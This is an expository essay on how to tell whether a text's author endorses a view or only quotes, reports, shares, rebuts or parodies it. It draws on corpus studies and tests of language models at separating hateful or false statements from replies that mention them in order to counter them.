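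Presuppositions are hard to detect from a list of verbs. Linguists call verbs such as "know", "realize" and "forget" factive because they present what follows as true. De Marneffe and colleagues found that this classification accounted for only about 13% of the variation in their readers' ratings. The grammatical person of the verb's subject accounted for about as much, and the individual verb for about 23%. Grammatical person also affects which view a sentence expresses. "The mayor doesn't know that cars should be banned" suggests that the writer wants a ban, but "I don't know that cars should be banned" is usually a polite way of disagreeing with one. All eight readers of a similar remark in the CommitmentBank ("I don't know uh that I would ever want a cat") thought the speaker leaned against having a cat.

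A presupposition is even harder to attribute when it appears in reported speech. If a journalist writes "The mayor said that the council still hasn't realised that cars should be banned", the mayor clearly supports the ban, but the journalist may or may not. FactBank's annotators regularly disagreed about such sentences. Labelling the journalist's view "unclear" is more accurate than forcing a choice.

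### Why mention is not the same as non-commitment

Whether an author uses words or only mentions them does not determine whether the author is committed to them. All four combinations occur, so a program could not find the endorsements just by recognising mentioned language and removing it.

| | Author commits to the view | Author does not commit to the view |
|---|---|---|
| **Words used** | Cars should be banned from the city centre. | Six in ten residents think that cars should be banned from the city centre. |
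| **Words mentioned** | "Cars should be banned from the city centre." I could not have put it better. | Put this sentence into the active voice: Cars should be banned from the city centre. |

The report about the residents fails Wilson's substitution test because "Six in ten residents think that sentence" is ungrammatical. The reporter uses the words to describe the residents' opinion about cars and remains neutral about it. The writer who said they could not have put it better quoted someone else's sentence and then adopted it.

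Gligorić and colleagues make the same distinction and add that much harmful language is implicit, for example in questions that don't commit the speaker to a definite claim. They also count more kinds of language as mentions than Wilson's corpus does in practice.

By Wilson's test, three of the eight invented passages about cars mention the sentence: the magazine's direct quotation, the novel and the grammar exercise. Removing these leaves five passages, of which only the blog post endorses the ban. A wider definition of mention would probably remove the news report and the rebuttal too, but the parody and the debate speech would remain. Filtering out mentions can also discard real endorsements. If the magazine had followed the baker's words with "She is right", it would have endorsed the ban, but a program that deleted quotations would have removed the evidence of that endorsement.

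## Quoted and reported views

The magazine that profiled Maria Holt printed her exact words, but newspapers more often paraphrase. In *PARC 3.0*, Pareti describes a collection of 19,712 attributions, mostly from *Wall Street Journal* news articles, each linking something said, thought or known to its source. About 72% use no quotation marks, 14% quote the whole content, and 14% quote only part of it.

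### Four ways to report a view

| Form | Passage | What the reporter answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "Cars should be banned from the city centre," said Maria Holt. | Her view and her wording |
| Indirect report | Maria Holt said that cars should be banned from the city centre. | Her view |
| Mixed quotation | Maria Holt said that cars should be "banned" from the city centre. | Her view and one of her words |
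| Free indirect style | Maria Holt watched another van back into her awning. Cars should be banned from the city centre. Today, if possible. | Unclear |

*Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (Hu, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that indirect reports give journalists the most freedom, because journalists can partly rewrite what the speaker said. Holt may have said "I'd have the lot of them out by Christmas", which the indirect report in the table conveys fairly well. Or she may have said that somebody ought to do something about the cars on market days, which a reporter in a hurry could turn into the same indirect report.

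A direct quotation gives the speaker's exact words, but the reporter decides where it starts and stops. If Holt went on to say "at least, that's what my daughter keeps telling me", the magazine has misrepresented her even though it quoted her accurately. In a mixed quotation, readers also have to work out why the reporter put quotation marks around "banned". The reporter may want to show that it was Holt's own word, or may want to avoid endorsing it.

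Free indirect style presents a person's thoughts in the narrator's own sentences, without quotation marks or "she said". Novelists often use it, and some magazine writers do too. The second sentence of the example is identical to the opening sentence of the Bridge Street blog post. Only the van and the awning suggest that the thought is Holt's, and the journalist may share it.

### How the reporting verb shifts the author's stance

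The verb "said" leaves the reporter neutral, but other verbs can commit the reporter to something. Testing the sentence with two continuations, "and that is right" and "but that is wrong", helps to show what the commitment is.

A reporter who writes "Holt claimed that cars should be banned" could continue with "but that is wrong" or "and that is right". The reporter hasn't taken a side, though "claimed" hints at doubt. After "Holt pointed out that cars should be banned", "but that is wrong" sounds like a contradiction, because the reporter has endorsed the ban while appearing only to report Holt's view.

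"Admitted" also usually presents the view as correct, and it implies that Holt had a reason to keep quiet, perhaps that her customers drive to the shop. This makes the report better evidence of what she thinks, if the reporter is right about her reluctance. But "Holt admitted that she wanted cars banned" presents only her wish as a fact and leaves the reporter neutral about the ban.

Readers notice the verbs that introduce quotations. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Cole and Shaw (1974), who replaced "said" in news stories with stronger verbs such as "argued" and "insisted". Readers found the altered stories more exciting and less objective, and thought the speakers were more rash.

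Hu and colleagues studied the reporting verbs in 6.7 million direct quotations of 14,031 American politicians, published by 989 US outlets between 2013 and 2020. They classed 32 common verbs, such as "say", as objective and 152, such as "boast", as nonobjective. Over 80% of the quotations used "say" or "tell". Strongly partisan outlets used nonobjective verbs most often, but centrist outlets increased their use the most, by about 0.6 percentage points, or a fifth, over seven years. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets used these verbs up to 2% more often for politicians of the opposing party.

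The difference is small, and it doesn't measure disagreement directly, because the nonobjective list includes verbs such as "rasped", which describes a voice. But it suggests that an outlet's choice of verb depends partly on its opinion of the speaker.

An annotator can't rely on a list of each verb's stance, because Pareti found 527 different verbs introducing attributions, and 40% of them did so only once. In 8% of attributions, the link was a phrase such as "according to" or an adverb such as "reportedly" rather than a verb. Pareti's original scheme included a label for the author's stance, but PARC 3.0 doesn't have it.

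### What a report is evidence of

A report that Holt wants a ban is indirect evidence that she does, because it depends on the reporter having understood her and on her having meant what she said. A report inside another report is even less direct. In the articles that Pareti's annotators checked for nested attributions, about a fifth of all attributions were inside another one. Only 1.7% of these nested attributions were direct quotations, so readers rarely see the original words.

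The same report is weak evidence about the reporter, who may have quoted Holt because she was the first shopkeeper to answer the door. A large number of quotations can still be evidence about whoever chose them. Hu and colleagues cite Lazaridou, Krestel and Naumann (2017), whose program could reliably distinguish two news outlets using only the quotations they printed. This is evidence that the outlets selected quotations differently, but it would not show what either outlet thinks about cars.

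The larger difficulty is that reporters don't quote people at random. *Quotebank* (Vaucher, Spitz and colleagues, 2021) contains 178 million different quotations, each with a named speaker, from 162 million English news articles published between 2008 and 2020. Its 918,286 speakers have an average of just under 200 quotations each, but Barack Obama has about 1.5 million. The ten most quoted people, nine politicians and Pope Francis, supply about 2% of all the quotations.

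*Quotegraph* (Čuljak, West and colleagues, 2025) uses Quotebank to build a network that links each speaker to the people they mention. Men appear in about 87% of the links, and Americans make up 48.4% of the link ends (speakers and people mentioned). Sportspeople are the largest occupational group. These figures are only a rough guide to who is quoted in the news, because they include people who are merely mentioned and leave out quotations that mention nobody. Still, anyone who treated the views of quoted people as the views of the public would be relying mainly on men, many of them athletes.

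Texts often report the views of less prominent people without naming them. Proper names make up only 40% of the sources in PARC 3.0, and most of the others are pronouns or common nouns such as "analysts" and "officials". A collection that requires a named speaker will therefore leave out statements like "residents say that cars should be banned", even though such a statement is better evidence of what people in the city want than another quotation from the mayor.

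### One statement, thousands of passages

Suppose a news agency buys the profile of Holt, the baker, and 200 local news sites print it. Then 3,000 readers repost the paragraph in which she calls for a ban. The frequency count for her view is now 3,201, although she expressed it only once.

Real news contains many such copies. Before they looked for speakers, Vaucher and colleagues had 676.8 million passages containing a quotation but only 394.9 million different quotations, an average of 1.7 passages each. The spread is very uneven, and their plot of repetitions extends to about 10,000 appearances for a single quotation. These figures understate the copying, because outlets trim and alter what they copy, and each version then counts as a new quotation. This probably explains part of Obama's total, which would otherwise mean that he made about 350 separate quoted statements a day for more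 than eleven years.

Čuljak and colleagues dealt with altered copies by grouping quotations that share at least eight consecutive words and keeping only the longest version in each group. They explain that without this step, two versions of one remark can be attributed to different speakers. But the rule can also merge remarks that different people made separately. "Cars should be banned from the city centre" is exactly eight words long, so if a thousand campaigners each said it to a different reporter, the rule would keep only one quotation, even though the campaigners are separate people who may have influenced one another. How to weight duplicates is partly a statistical matter, but any weighting requires somebody to first separate copies of one remark from the same words spoken by different people.

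Statements also move between kinds of text. In *SocialQuotes*, Palowitch, Alvari and colleagues (2024) collected over 32 million social media posts that web authors had embedded in their pages, all from Common Crawl, the web archive behind C4. The researchers treat these posts as quotations and had crowdworkers label the role that about 8,300 of them play on the page. An angry post about parking can therefore reach a training corpus inside a neutral news article.

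### Does sharing mean agreeing?

Each of the 3,000 people who reposted Holt's paragraph chose to do so, whereas the news sites' software may have published it automatically. In Goffman's terms, the reposters are all animators of her words, but it is unclear whether they are also principals. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that reposting has no direct counterpart in offline communication. A repost can express endorsement or merely pass a message along, and this ambiguity lets people later deny that they meant to endorse it.

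In *What Do Retweets Indicate?*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues (2015) report a July 2014 survey of 316 people about why they retweet, or repost, messages on Twitter (now X). Respondents rated statements about their reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The most common reason, given by 94%, was that the message interested them. Agreement with the message was a less common reason, and it mattered less to the 33 respondents who were bloggers, journalists or reporters than to the others.

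| "When retweeting, it is important that the message is something that I..." | Reporters who said yes | Reporters who said no | Others who said yes | Others who said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree with | 57% | 17.9% | 75% | 3.8% |
| endorse | 57.1% | 21.4% | 69.5% | 6.6% |

Metaxas and colleagues also found 2,585 Twitter profiles that combined a word for retweeting with "agreement" or "endorsement", typically to say that retweeting something does not mean endorsing it. In a random tenth of these profiles, about 53% belonged to people in the media and 13% to politicians. The researchers argue that nobody would need such a disclaimer unless readers usually took a retweet as endorsement.

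The survey supports a link between reposting and agreement, but it doesn't show what share of reposts express agreement. Someone may consider agreement important in general and still repost an outrageous remark to warn friends about it. The researchers recruited respondents through their own social and professional contacts, and more than two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. People may also prefer to describe themselves as careful about what they share.

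Later research has often relied on this result. *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (2020), a study of Finnish Twitter, cites the survey to justify treating retweets without added text as endorsements. It also cites evidence that people tend to retweet others with the same political leaning. *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media* (2021) also treats plain retweets as endorsements but treats comments and retweets with added text as less clear. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) notes that researchers disagree and makes the weaker assumption that a retweet shows agreement or at least an appeal to like-minded people.

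*Perceived community alignment increases information sharing* (2023) reports that people were especially likely to share content when they expected their social circle to see it as they did, even after the researchers controlled for participants' own interest in the content and opinion of it. A further experiment indicated that feeling generally similar to others makes people share more. A repost may therefore be evidence of what the sharer expects friends to think, as well as what the sharer thinks.

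An annotator could reasonably label bare reposts "shared" and count them separately from endorsements. Words added to a repost usually show whether the person endorses it, as with "Exactly this" or "Can you believe this woman?" above Holt's paragraph. If the annotator can tell who the journalists are, their bare reposts should get less weight than other people's. If a scraper keeps the words of a repost but loses the label that marks it as one, Holt's remark will look as if 3,000 people wrote it themselves.

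### Facts that readers take for opinions

A person who comments "Six in ten residents want the cars gone" below a news story may only be passing on the survey result, but readers may take the comment as support for the ban. Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, studied this kind of mismatch in public comments on Facebook pages from May and June 2019. They chose exchanges in which one person commented, a second replied, and the first then responded or reacted. They used a Facebook advertisement to recruit 9,174 people who had started such an exchange and 7,129 who had replied in one.

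The writers rated how far they had been trying to share a fact, share an opinion, ask for either, or make a joke. The repliers rated the same aims for the comment they had answered. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("definitely"), writers gave an average of 3.4 for sharing an opinion and repliers gave 3.8. Repliers did not overestimate how far writers were trying to share facts. Phrases such as "in fact" were slightly more common when writers meant to state a fact, but they did not make readers more likely to think the writer was stating one.

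Too few people responded for the researchers to survey both sides of the same exchange. The averages therefore show that readers as a group see more opinion than writers intend, but not how many comments anyone misread. The researchers did have six annotators, acting as readers, label 330 of the writers' comments. Among comments whose writers meant to share a fact, those that annotators labelled as opinions led to slightly more uncivil discussions. A larger analysis that used a program in place of human readers had a similar result.

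People who label a corpus judge it as readers, like the repliers, so their labels could overstate how often authors endorse views. Programs trained on those labels may make the same error. Chang and colleagues trained one program on readers' judgments and another on writers' own accounts, then tested both on predicting what writers had intended. The program trained on readers' judgments did modestly worse, by about 3.4% on average across four aims, and the gap was smaller for sharing opinions.

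### Finding quotations by machine

In a web-scale corpus, a program has to find each report, then identify its source. Quotebank's method shows how far this can go with little manual labelling:

1. Extract text inside quotation marks, and list the names of known people nearby.
2. Start from one pattern, a quotation followed by "said" and a name. An earlier program, which Pavllo, Piccardi and West (2018) present in *Quootstrap*, finds quotations that fit the pattern, looks for the same quotations elsewhere, and learns new patterns from them.
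3. Find further copies of these quotations in articles where none of the learned patterns fits. They provide harder examples with known answers.
4. Train a language model on the examples, with the names and quotations hidden so that it has to learn from the surrounding text.
5. Apply the model to every article. If a quotation appears several times, add up the evidence from all the copies before choosing a speaker.

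The model identified the right speaker for 86.9% of the test quotations, compared with 52.8% for picking the nearest name. Crowdworkers had labelled the quotations, which deliberately included many difficult cases. Vaucher and colleagues examined the 155 errors and found that about a quarter involved obvious patterns that the model should have recognised. About a fifth came from failing to work out whom a word such as "he" referred to, and another fifth were not really the model's errors, for example because the crowdworkers had chosen the wrong speaker.

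Pavllo and colleagues' program found about 40% of all quotations, and 90% of its answers were correct, but it found a considerably larger share of the frequently reported quotations. A prime minister's remark is likely to be reported more often than a baker's, so it is also more likely to appear in the data under the right name.

*Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy on fiction, the best recent figure. Its system runs more than 1,000 times faster than methods using large language models, which matters for a corpus of billions of pages. But dialogue in novels differs from quotation in news, and Vaucher and colleagues warn that systems built for one tend to do poorly on the other.

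All these systems depend on quotation marks. Quotebank contains only direct quotations, as does Zhang and Liu's *DirectQuote* (2021), a set of 10,279 hand-labelled quotations from online news. If web news had the same mix of forms as the *Wall Street Journal*, a program limited to fully direct quotations would find only 14 of every 100 attributions and, at Quotebank's accuracy, credit about 12 to the right person. Quotation marks may also enclose something other than a quotation, such as a film title. When one quotation contains another, Quotebank keeps only the inner one, which removes a link from the source chain.

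Pareti's own system also handles indirect and mixed reports, and it has to identify the source, the linking words and the content exactly. It found 65% of the attributions in its test articles, and 78% of those it reported were correct. Human annotators also had trouble, with an average agreement of 79% on which attributions were present.

Much of the difficulty is deciding where an indirect report ends. About 12% of the attributed passages in PARC 3.0 are split into separate pieces, and 1,727 attributions span at least two sentences, with one spanning 27. If a paragraph begins "Holt said that trade was suffering" and continues "Cars should be banned from the city centre", the second sentence could express her view or the journalist's.

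Newer work records more about each report. *FactAppeal* (2025) marks factual claims in news with their sources, the type of source, such as an expert or a witness, and whether the quotation is direct or indirect. But it focuses on facts, and correctly identifying a source doesn't show whether the journalist agrees with it or quotes it only to argue against it. Free indirect style is even harder to attribute. The passage about the van and the awning has no quotation marks or reporting verb, so a program would probably credit the ban to the journalist.

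## Views stated in order to be rejected

A journalist who quotes Maria Holt on banning cars can stay neutral. The letter writer repeats the same view but opposes it, because her father cannot walk from the ring road to his dentist. Both authors mention the view without endorsing it, but only the letter shows what its author thinks of the ban.

Writers reject views in several ways, and most rejections also commit the writer to something else.

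| Form | Passage | What the author rejects | What the author accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Cars should not be banned from the city centre. | The ban | At least that there should be no ban |
| Rebuttal | People say that cars should be banned from the city centre, but half the customers on Market Square come by car. | The ban | That the ban would hurt trade |
| Concession | Granted, cars are convenient, but they should be banned from the city centre. | That convenience is reason enough to keep cars | That cars are convenient, and the ban |
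| Counterspeech | You call people who drive into town vermin. They are my neighbours, and some of them cannot walk. | That drivers are vermin | That drivers deserve some respect |

A search for passages that contain both "cars" and "banned" counts "Cars should not be banned from the city centre" as support for a ban. A search for the exact sentence "Cars should be banned from the city centre" would miss that denial, but it would still find "It is nonsense that cars should be banned from the city centre".

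Concessions are easy to mistake for the author's conclusion. "Granted, cars are convenient" can introduce an argument against cars, but a program that reads only that clause will label the author as defending them. The author does accept that cars are convenient, because "Granted, cars are convenient, but that is wrong" is a contradiction. "Even if cars are convenient" commits the author to less, since people often say "even if" about things they doubt. An annotator therefore needs two labels for a concession, one for the point the author grants and one for the conclusion.

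### Why a naive count credits both sides

Someone who rebuts a view usually endorses a contrary one in the same passage. Suppose a newspaper prints 400 letters about whether to ban cars from the city centre. A hundred of the writers support a ban and 300 oppose it. Fifty of the supporters and 240 of the opponents also state the other side's view in order to answer it.

| | Letters that endorse it | Letters that state it to rebut it | Frequency count |
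|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Keep the centre open to cars | 300 | 50 | 350 |

Opponents outnumber supporters by three to one, but the counts make opinion look evenly split. If all 400 writers had stated both views, each view would have a count of 400 whatever the real division of opinion. Polite and thorough writers make this distortion worse, because they are the most likely to set out the other side before answering it.

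Recording which view the author rejects only partly solves the problem, because a rejection reveals little about what the author would prefer instead. A resident who writes "Cars should not be banned from the city centre" may even think that the ban should cover the whole city, so an annotator who records "for cars" is guessing.

### Whether a denial shows that somebody holds the view

A rebuttal is evidence that its author rejects a view, but it may also be evidence that other people hold it. Stating a view and answering it takes effort and gives the view some publicity, so most writers probably do this only if they think some readers hold the view or might come to hold it. Writers also tend to know something about the people around them. So if someone rebuts a view, it is more likely that somebody nearby holds it.

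The linguist Talmy Givón similarly argued that people typically deny something when they assume that the listener believes it or when somebody has already brought it up. A notice on an office kettle that reads "This water is not poisoned" would worry most of the staff. A letter in the local paper arguing that drivers should not run pedestrians over would make readers wonder whether somebody had argued that they should.

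A rebuttal is good evidence that somebody holds the view it rejects, but not of how many people do. One outrageous remark by a councillor can provoke a thousand indignant replies. People also sometimes rebut views that nobody holds.

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack than the real one. If a columnist writes "These people want to ban every vehicle in the city, ambulances included", some kind of campaign probably exists, but it probably doesn't want to ban ambulances. The column is therefore evidence of a milder view on the same subject. It becomes better evidence if the columnist names the campaign and quotes its leaflet, because readers can then check the wording. Most of the evidence then comes from the quotation rather than the columnist's disagreement.

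**Pre-emptive rebuttal.** Writers also answer objections that nobody has made. For example, the position in "You might say that we should simply ban cars altogether" may be one the writer thought of herself. Philosophers and lawyers are trained to do this. Such a passage shows that the writer found the view tempting enough to need an answer, which is some evidence that a reader would find it tempting too, but only weak evidence that anyone already holds it. "You might say" is a useful warning that the view may be hypothetical. A writer who uses "people keep telling us" at least claims that real people hold the view, though she may have only one person in mind.

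**Laws against rare acts.** The number of texts that condemn an act is very little evidence of how many people approve of it. If a town's bylaws forbid driving into the fountain on Market Square, somebody may have done it once, or a clerk may have copied the rule from another town. Neither would show that any resident is in favour of it, since people do plenty of things that they don't think anyone should do. Murder is illegal nearly everywhere, and hardly anyone approves of it.

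A rebuttal is evidence that its author thought the view worth answering. It is also evidence of what other people think, to the extent that the author was in a position to know. Rebuttals by many authors who name different holders of the view and describe it in the same way are therefore much more informative than the same number of replies to one remark.

### Arguing well for a view one rejects

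Most rebuttals describe the opposing view in only a sentence or two. Two kinds of writing describe it well and at much greater length, which makes them harder to recognise as rebuttals.

A devil's advocate argues for a view without holding it, usually to test the case for the opposite. In a charitable restatement, an author sets out the strongest version of an opponent's argument before answering it. An opponent of a car ban might spend four paragraphs on clean air, quiet streets and children who could walk to school alone, all in her own words and without writing "they claim". She might begin the fifth paragraph with "I believed all this for years", which is the first sign that she no longer holds the view.

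The source chain handles both cases in principle. The advocate, ⟨author, advocate⟩, supports the ban, and the author, ⟨author⟩, opposes it or is at least neutral. In practice, the only sign of the extra link may be a sentence a page away. A paragraph drawn at random from this essay has a four in five chance of reading as a sincere endorsement. The continuation test has the same weakness. "But that is wrong" sounds like a contradiction after the third paragraph, even though the author goes on to write more or less that. For argumentative texts, an annotator should read the whole document before deciding on the author's stance.

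Writers sometimes say whether they hold the view they are presenting, which helps, but they are not always sincere. Someone who writes "just playing devil's advocate" may be arguing for a view they don't hold, or may be airing an unpopular opinion of their own so that they can disown it if the replies are hostile. If the same person plays devil's advocate for the same side every week, readers will suspect that they believe it.

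A charitable restatement of a view is usually better evidence of what its supporters think than a straw man is, because the author is trying to describe a position they would recognise. But the author may use an argument that no supporter has ever made, and a historian who relied on the restatement would then credit the supporters with more careful reasoning than they had.

### Counterspeech and the words it repeats

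Gligorić and colleagues use "counterspeech" to mean what people write online to counteract other people's harmful speech. Counterspeech often repeats the words it opposes, and researchers have tested whether language models can distinguish it from harmful speech. Gligorić and colleagues published the most detailed experiment on this question so far in 2024, though the models they tested, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4, are now old.

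The study used existing collections that pair a harmful statement with a reply. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, were a mix of real social media posts and texts by recruited participants. One reads in part, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original averaged 3.44 words. A search for whole sentences would therefore find few of the replies, but a keyword search could find them. Two annotators checked 160 statements and confirmed that the originals used the harmful words and the replies mentioned them.

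The models then did two tasks. In the first, they decided whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. In the second, they decided whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. A correct answer to the second task clears every reply. These are GPT-4's error rates:

| Error by GPT-4 | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a reply for use | 20.00% | 23.44% |
| Took an original for mention | 4.44% | 3.89% |
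| Called a reply hateful or misinformation | 8.89% | 10.21% |
| The same, for replies with quotation marks | 28.57% | 25.00% |
| The same, for replies without quotation marks | 7.23% | 9.84% |
| The same, after a prompt that taught the distinction | 1.55% | 4.18% |

GPT-4 was about twice as likely to mistake the words quoted in a reply for the writer's own as to call the reply harmful, so it often recognised that a text was harmless but misjudged how it presented the words. Moderators mainly need to know whether a text is harmful, but counting endorsements depends on something closer to telling whether the writer is using the words or quoting them. If a program with GPT-4's error rates for hate speech sorted 1,000 passages, of which 100 endorsed a hateful view and 900 answered it, it would find about 96 of the endorsements and wrongly count 180 of the replies, reporting 276 endorsements instead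 of 100.

The other models had different problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, misclassified only 8.05% of the replies to misinformation as use, but it also misclassified 49.76% of the original misinformation as mention. A smaller model trained to detect fake news classified 97.93% of the replies as misinformation, presumably because it had learned to recognise the topic.

Across the misinformation and hate speech texts combined, GPT-4 called 15.78% of replies harmful when it had got the use-mention question wrong, and 4.54% when it had got it right. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that use-mention errors carry over into judgments of harm. The misinformation texts account for most of this result. For hate speech alone the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Two errors in 16 texts would give a rate of 12.5%. The link also doesn't prove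 that one error causes the other, because an awkwardly worded reply could confuse a model on both the use-mention question and the harm question.

GPT-4 did worse on replies that contained quotation marks, even though the marks show that the words belong to somebody else. The likely reason, according to Gligorić and colleagues, is that people quote the most offensive language word for word to distance themselves from it. The samples are very small. The percentages for hate speech are consistent with two errors in seven replies with quotation marks and six in 83 without, and those for misinformation with five errors in 20 replies with quotation marks. The difference for misinformation is statistically significant and the one for hate speech falls just short, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of either.

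**Vocabulary and tone.** GPT-4 was more likely to mislabel replies that contained "mRNA", "vaccine", "gene" or "please", and less likely to mislabel replies that contained "fake", "lying" or "misleading". A model that relies on strong words to detect disagreement will miss polite disagreement, and an estimate based on its labels will count polite opponents as supporters. GPT-4's labels also varied with the group under discussion. It labelled as hateful 12.15% of replies to hatred of Jewish people, compared with 0.76% of replies to hatred of migrants.

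Gligorić and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to define use and mention, explain that a text which mentions hateful language in order to debunk it is not hateful, give worked examples, and ask the model to reason step by step. The new prompt cut GPT-4's false positives on counterspeech by 82.61% for hate speech and 59.06% for misinformation. The hate speech figure is consistent with a fall from 23 errors to 4, so the true improvement could be noticeably smaller or larger. GPT-4's detection rate fell only slightly, from 80.00% to 77.61% for the original hate speech and from 91.98% to 89.57% for the original misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made fewer false positives, but its detection rate for misinformation fell by more than a quarter.

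This experiment is stronger evidence than the link between the tasks, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept the texts the same. But it doesn't quite show that GPT-4 learned to recognise mention. The prompt also told the model how to classify counterspeech, and GPT-4 may already have been able to recognise mention and lacked only that rule. Worked examples without the explanation or the step-by-step reasoning gave reductions of 43.48% and 48.32%.

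### HateCheck and the tests that followed

Researchers knew about this failure before GPT-4 existed. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short texts for testing programs that detect hate speech. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One complained that people "will be quoting someone, calling that person out" and that moderation systems would catch them for it. The set includes 173 denouncements that quote hate and 141 that refer to it without quotation marks, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Another 133 texts negate a hateful statement, for example by denying that anyone in a group deserves to die.

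The first programs given the test were two versions of BERT (an early language model) and two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. In a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested two small open models on an extended version of HateCheck with the same number of texts. One of them, Llama 3 8B, was tested with seven definitions of hate speech in turn. The table shows the share of texts that each program correctly classified as not hateful, with Llama's worst and best results across the seven definitions.

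| What the text does | BERT (two versions) | Perspective | SiftNinja | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denounces hate and quotes it | 26.6%, 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% | 3% to 34% |
| Denounces hate and refers to it | 29.1%, 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% | 13% to 33% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 12.8%, 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 49% to 69% |

SiftNinja's scores are less impressive than they look, because it caught only 7.9% of the plainest hate, such as "I hate [group]". A program that never labelled anything hateful would score 100% on every row of this table.

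Llama handled negation far better than BERT and Perspective had, but even its best results on counterspeech were only slightly above BERT's. It correctly classified 3% of the denouncements that quoted hateful content under a basic definition and 34% under one modelled on the rules of Reddit, a discussion site, but only 22% under one that explicitly excluded criticism of hateful content. Its overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the failure. These results suggest that the large gains GPT-4 made from a better prompt may not carry over to small models, although the prompts and texts were different.

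HateCheck is also an odd counterexample to the idea that people only rebut what somebody believes. Röttger and colleagues produced most of its texts from templates, inserting the names of seven groups into the same sentences, and put them on a public website. If a scraper copied them into a training corpus, it would add about 300 denouncements that weren't written in reply to anyone.

### What newer models score

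Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The nearest thing to a score for one of those models is in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, for which Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 416 test sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 pairs, both sentences contain the same slur against women, and only the second condemns it. A program gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so calling everything harmless earns no credit. The best of five simple programs labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of the pairs. An unnamed frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly.

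Yadav and Bhardwaj call that perfect score an optimistic ceiling, because the same model had helped write the test and seen its design. The labels are also debatable. Their main example of a misogynistic sentence translates as "She was called [slur]", which by itself only reports what somebody said. The model marked two sentence patterns of this sort as borderline before it gave the expected answer. Someone counting views would label such sentences neutral, and a model that did so would have lost marks.

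Other recent audits cover related mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries in 2024 and found that they flagged too much counterspeech. On one set of long online comments, the services flagged between 3.3% (Perspective) and 58.4% (Google's Natural Language service) of the harmless texts, though most of those texts were not counterspeech. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group, while other systems gave more weight to the whole sentence.

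*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves with pride. None agreed reliably with the judgments of community members. The paper also concludes that a definition in the prompt cannot supply the contextual judgment these cases need. This is less hopeful than GPT-4's improvement with counterspeech, but the task is harder in one respect. A writer who condemns a slur usually shows it in the text, whereas whether a slur is reclaimed may depend on who is speaking.

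The newest models probably do better on plain counterspeech than GPT-4 did, since they have improved so much at other language tasks. There seems to be no public independent test of a 2026 frontier model on paired statements and replies. Anyone who uses such a model to label rebuttals should therefore first try it on a few hundred pairs from the corpus they are labeling, including some with polite replies.

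## Parody, fiction and role-play

Someone who rebuts a view usually makes the disagreement plain in the text. A humour columnist who jokingly proposes a ban on cars, prams and shoes doesn't, and relies on her readers to see that she isn't serious. Novelists and people playing a role also write sentences that look like assertions but aren't.

### Irony as echo and as pretence

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes someone else's thought. Wilson (2006) explains in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* that the speaker attributes an utterance or thought to someone and tacitly dissociates herself from it. Suppose the council promised that a car ban would help the shops. A shopkeeper looks out at an empty Market Square and says, "Well, the ban has been marvellous for trade." On this account, she is repeating the council's promise to show how foolish it was.

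Clark and Gerrig replied in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) that the speaker is pretending to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience. The shopkeeper pretends to be a gullible supporter of the ban, addressing people gullible enough to believe him. She expects her real listeners to recognise the pretence and what she thinks of both the supporter and his audience.

On either account she doesn't believe that the ban has helped trade, so an annotator should not record an endorsement. Both accounts also add a link to the source chain, which becomes ⟨shopkeeper, council⟩ for the echo and ⟨shopkeeper, gullible supporter⟩ for the pretence. An echo repeats an existing thought, so on that account the remark is some evidence that somebody believed, or at least hoped, that the ban would help trade, whereas on the pretence account the shopkeeper may have invented the supporter.

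The accounts also suggest different targets. An echo expresses the author's attitude to a thought, whereas a pretence may be aimed mainly at the kind of person who would say it. The columnist could therefore be a cyclist who wants the car ban but is tired of the zealots on her own side. Popa-Wyatt (2014) combines the two accounts and distinguishes a pretended, perhaps exaggerated, thought from a real or possible one. In the column, the pretended proposal is to ban shoes and the real one is to ban cars. She clearly rejects the shoe ban, and readers will probably guess that she thinks little of the car ban too, but an annotator with only the column should label her stance on the car ban "unclear" or, at most, "probably against".

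### Poe's law

Irony works only if readers recognise it. In 2005 Nathan Poe wrote on a Christian internet forum that someone will always mistake a parody of creationism for the real thing unless it includes a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humour. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views in general.

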